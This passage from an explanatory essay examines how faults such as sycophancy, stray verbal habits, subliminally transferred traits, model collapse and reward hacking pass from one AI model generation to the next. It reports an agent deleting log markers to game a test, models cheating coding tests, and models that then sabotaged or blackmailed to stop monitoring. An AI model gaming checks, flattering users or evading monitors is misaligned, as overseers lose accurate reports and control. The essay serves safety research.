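A target of 0.55 is at least an improvement on 0.40. With a target of 0.70, the lineage passes the true optimum, so its true regret falls and then rises to 28 percent of its starting value, while the evaluator's measure improves throughout.

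### The lineage that never learned the error

Selection can correct the fault only by favouring agents that kept the right behaviour because they never learned from the faulty evaluator. A company with a single current checkpoint has no such agents unless it has kept an older checkpoint or trained another against a different evaluator.

Selection also has to depend on real results. If a company compares the two lineages using the faulty evaluator, the correct one looks worse. In the example, it would lose about half a percent per generation relative to the other, so selection would eventually eliminate the only lineage that could correct the error.

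Lo and Zhao give a real case of a faulty evaluator from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. One test used markers in the agents' logs to detect when they falsely reported using a tool. A descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

The theorem represents each agent's behaviour as a single number. The incidents and experiments below are relevant to parts of the theorem, but none measures the two rates.

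### Flattery learned from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

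As expected from the theorem, the model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and the company released the model.

OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day. The previous version served as the lineage that had never learned the error. Correction took days because OpenAI acted on evidence from outside the original tests and replaced one model with the other outright, so it didn't have to wait for a small advantage to add up.

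The model acquired this fault in training, from a kind of signal that only deployment provides. Because OpenAI withdrew the model, the incident doesn't show whether a successor would have inherited the flattery or more training would have removed it. A successor might not inherit the fault through its parameters at all, since OpenAI describes its later training as starting from a pre-trained base model. The company also made several changes at once and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the match with the theorem remains an analogy.

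### A habit that outlasted its reward

A more trivial fault did pass from one release to the next. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use rose again with later models. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. In 76 percent of the data sets it checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

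The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with them. OpenAI had also reused its models' answers as training examples, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

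OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product not to mention goblins, which suppresses the habit but leaves it in the parameters.

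The fault arose in training, and a successor inherited it at least partly through data. Restarting from an untouched base model would not have prevented the fault if the new model had been trained on the same examples.

### Traits in unrelated-looking data

Filtering works only if the developer can recognise the trait in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this isn't always possible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs containing anything but correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's.

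*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes Cloud's work as finding that subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer can occur between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions, but that it is most consistent when both derive from the same model. Successive releases built on one base model meet this condition.

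The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues mostly trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With an addition of the best size, one student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. The figure fell to 13 percent when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training examples. Additions that were too small or too large transmitted the preference weakly or not at all, and the preference disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, as Cursor does with Composer. However, Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose method OpenAI has not disclosed.

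An evaluator can also pass on a trait, even if the student never reads anything it writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models, the students, write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model, made to prefer one animal, scored each list, and the student learned only from these scores. The researchers compared each student with a copy whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preference shifted measurably towards its own judge's animal.

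The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which suggests that developers who use one version of a model to grade the next could reduce the risk by using a judge from another family. They also tested judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these traits appeared in the students' answers.

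These experiments show that a successor can inherit a trait through data or scores that seem unrelated to it. In the animal experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher or judge its trait, so the trait didn't arise in deployment. They also stopped after one generation and didn't try to train the trait away.

### Models trained on model output

Small errors can also build up when each generation learns from text that the previous one wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). If a phrase makes up one in 10,000 items of the original text, a sample of 10,000 items will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that missed the phrase may never produce it, and then its successors can't learn it, just as a population without mutation can't recover a lost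 gene. Rare content therefore disappears first, and in the researchers' mathematical models all variety eventually does too.

The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained each generation on text the previous one produced, then measured its perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. It rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10 percent of it in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

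*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers seldom throw away their old data. In its mathematical analysis, error keeps growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but soon levels off if real and synthetic data accumulate together. Accumulated damage similarly levels off if a lineage keeps erasing some of it.

Some harm can remain after error levels off. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on such an accumulated mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data set grows. This result is consistent with the reply, since error can stay bounded from one generation to the next even when extra data no longer reduces it.

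*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) predicts that error nearly levels off if some real text remains and keeps growing if none does. It tests this on seven-generation chains of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, using five mixtures ranging from entirely real to entirely synthetic text. Each generation starts from a fresh copy of GPT-2, so faults can pass between generations only through the text.

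Of the faults discussed here, model collapse has the most direct evidence of inheritance over several generations. The errors arise in training and sampling, not from contact with users, although text from deployed models that is published online can carry them into later data sets. Keeping real data in the training set limits the damage, but this doesn't show that training on real text would repair a model that has already collapsed. Model collapse also isn't evidence about the effect of continuing to train from a deployed checkpoint, since a developer can do that using only new human data.

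### Misbehaviour that later training hides

A developer who starts a successor from a faulty checkpoint may hope that further training will remove the fault. The best evidence on whether it does comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before any test can fail.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned such tricks in real training environments for coding also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The group then gave these models standard safety training. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

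Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the spread of misbehaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to do things such as frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Runs in which it never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

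Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of later training more directly. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. After that, it gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for answers in the format of a computer program, 0.41 percent were still harmful. The researchers stress that some of the fault survived, but the low rate also means that later training removed most of it.

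They make a stronger case that ordinary tests can miss a fault with models trained on both good and bad examples. When a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions but to 22 percent of questions in the programming format. The format worked as a cue, much as the direction sensor did for the simulated robots, but the model had learned to respond to it by behaving badly. A developer who compares checkpoints without this cue can't select against the fault, because good and bad checkpoints score the same.

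Another approach, inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with being harmful. MacDiarmid's group reported that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent. Jose and Stastny also found that it worked, though they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction can become a cue for misbehaviour.

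Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before the faulty training began. This would be useful when the original developer doesn't control a lineage's later training. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, as intended. But once it had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than without them (0.25 to 0.36).

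In all these experiments the fault came from training, not from use by customers. Each later round of training started from the faulty parameters, so the experiments test what a successor would inherit, but only over one step and not a series of releases. The theorem doesn't predict their results because it treats behaviour as a single inclination, so a lineage can't be right in one context and wrong in another.

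### Repairing the evaluator

In Lo and Zhao's model, correcting the target reduces true regret far faster than waiting for selection. If developers noticed the error once the lineage had settled at 0.55 and moved the target to 0.60, the same search and learning would cut true regret to 1 percent of its original value in about three generations instead of nearly 1,900. This assumes the lineage can unlearn its error as easily as it learned it, which the experiments on reward hacking give reason to doubt.

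Finding the errors can take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers checked the training environments beforehand but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some environments revealed the answers, for instance by leaving the official solution in a project's version history, and others set tasks with empty descriptions. Many of these errors came to light only because increasingly capable models were trying to maximise the reward, and by then a model may already have learned from them.
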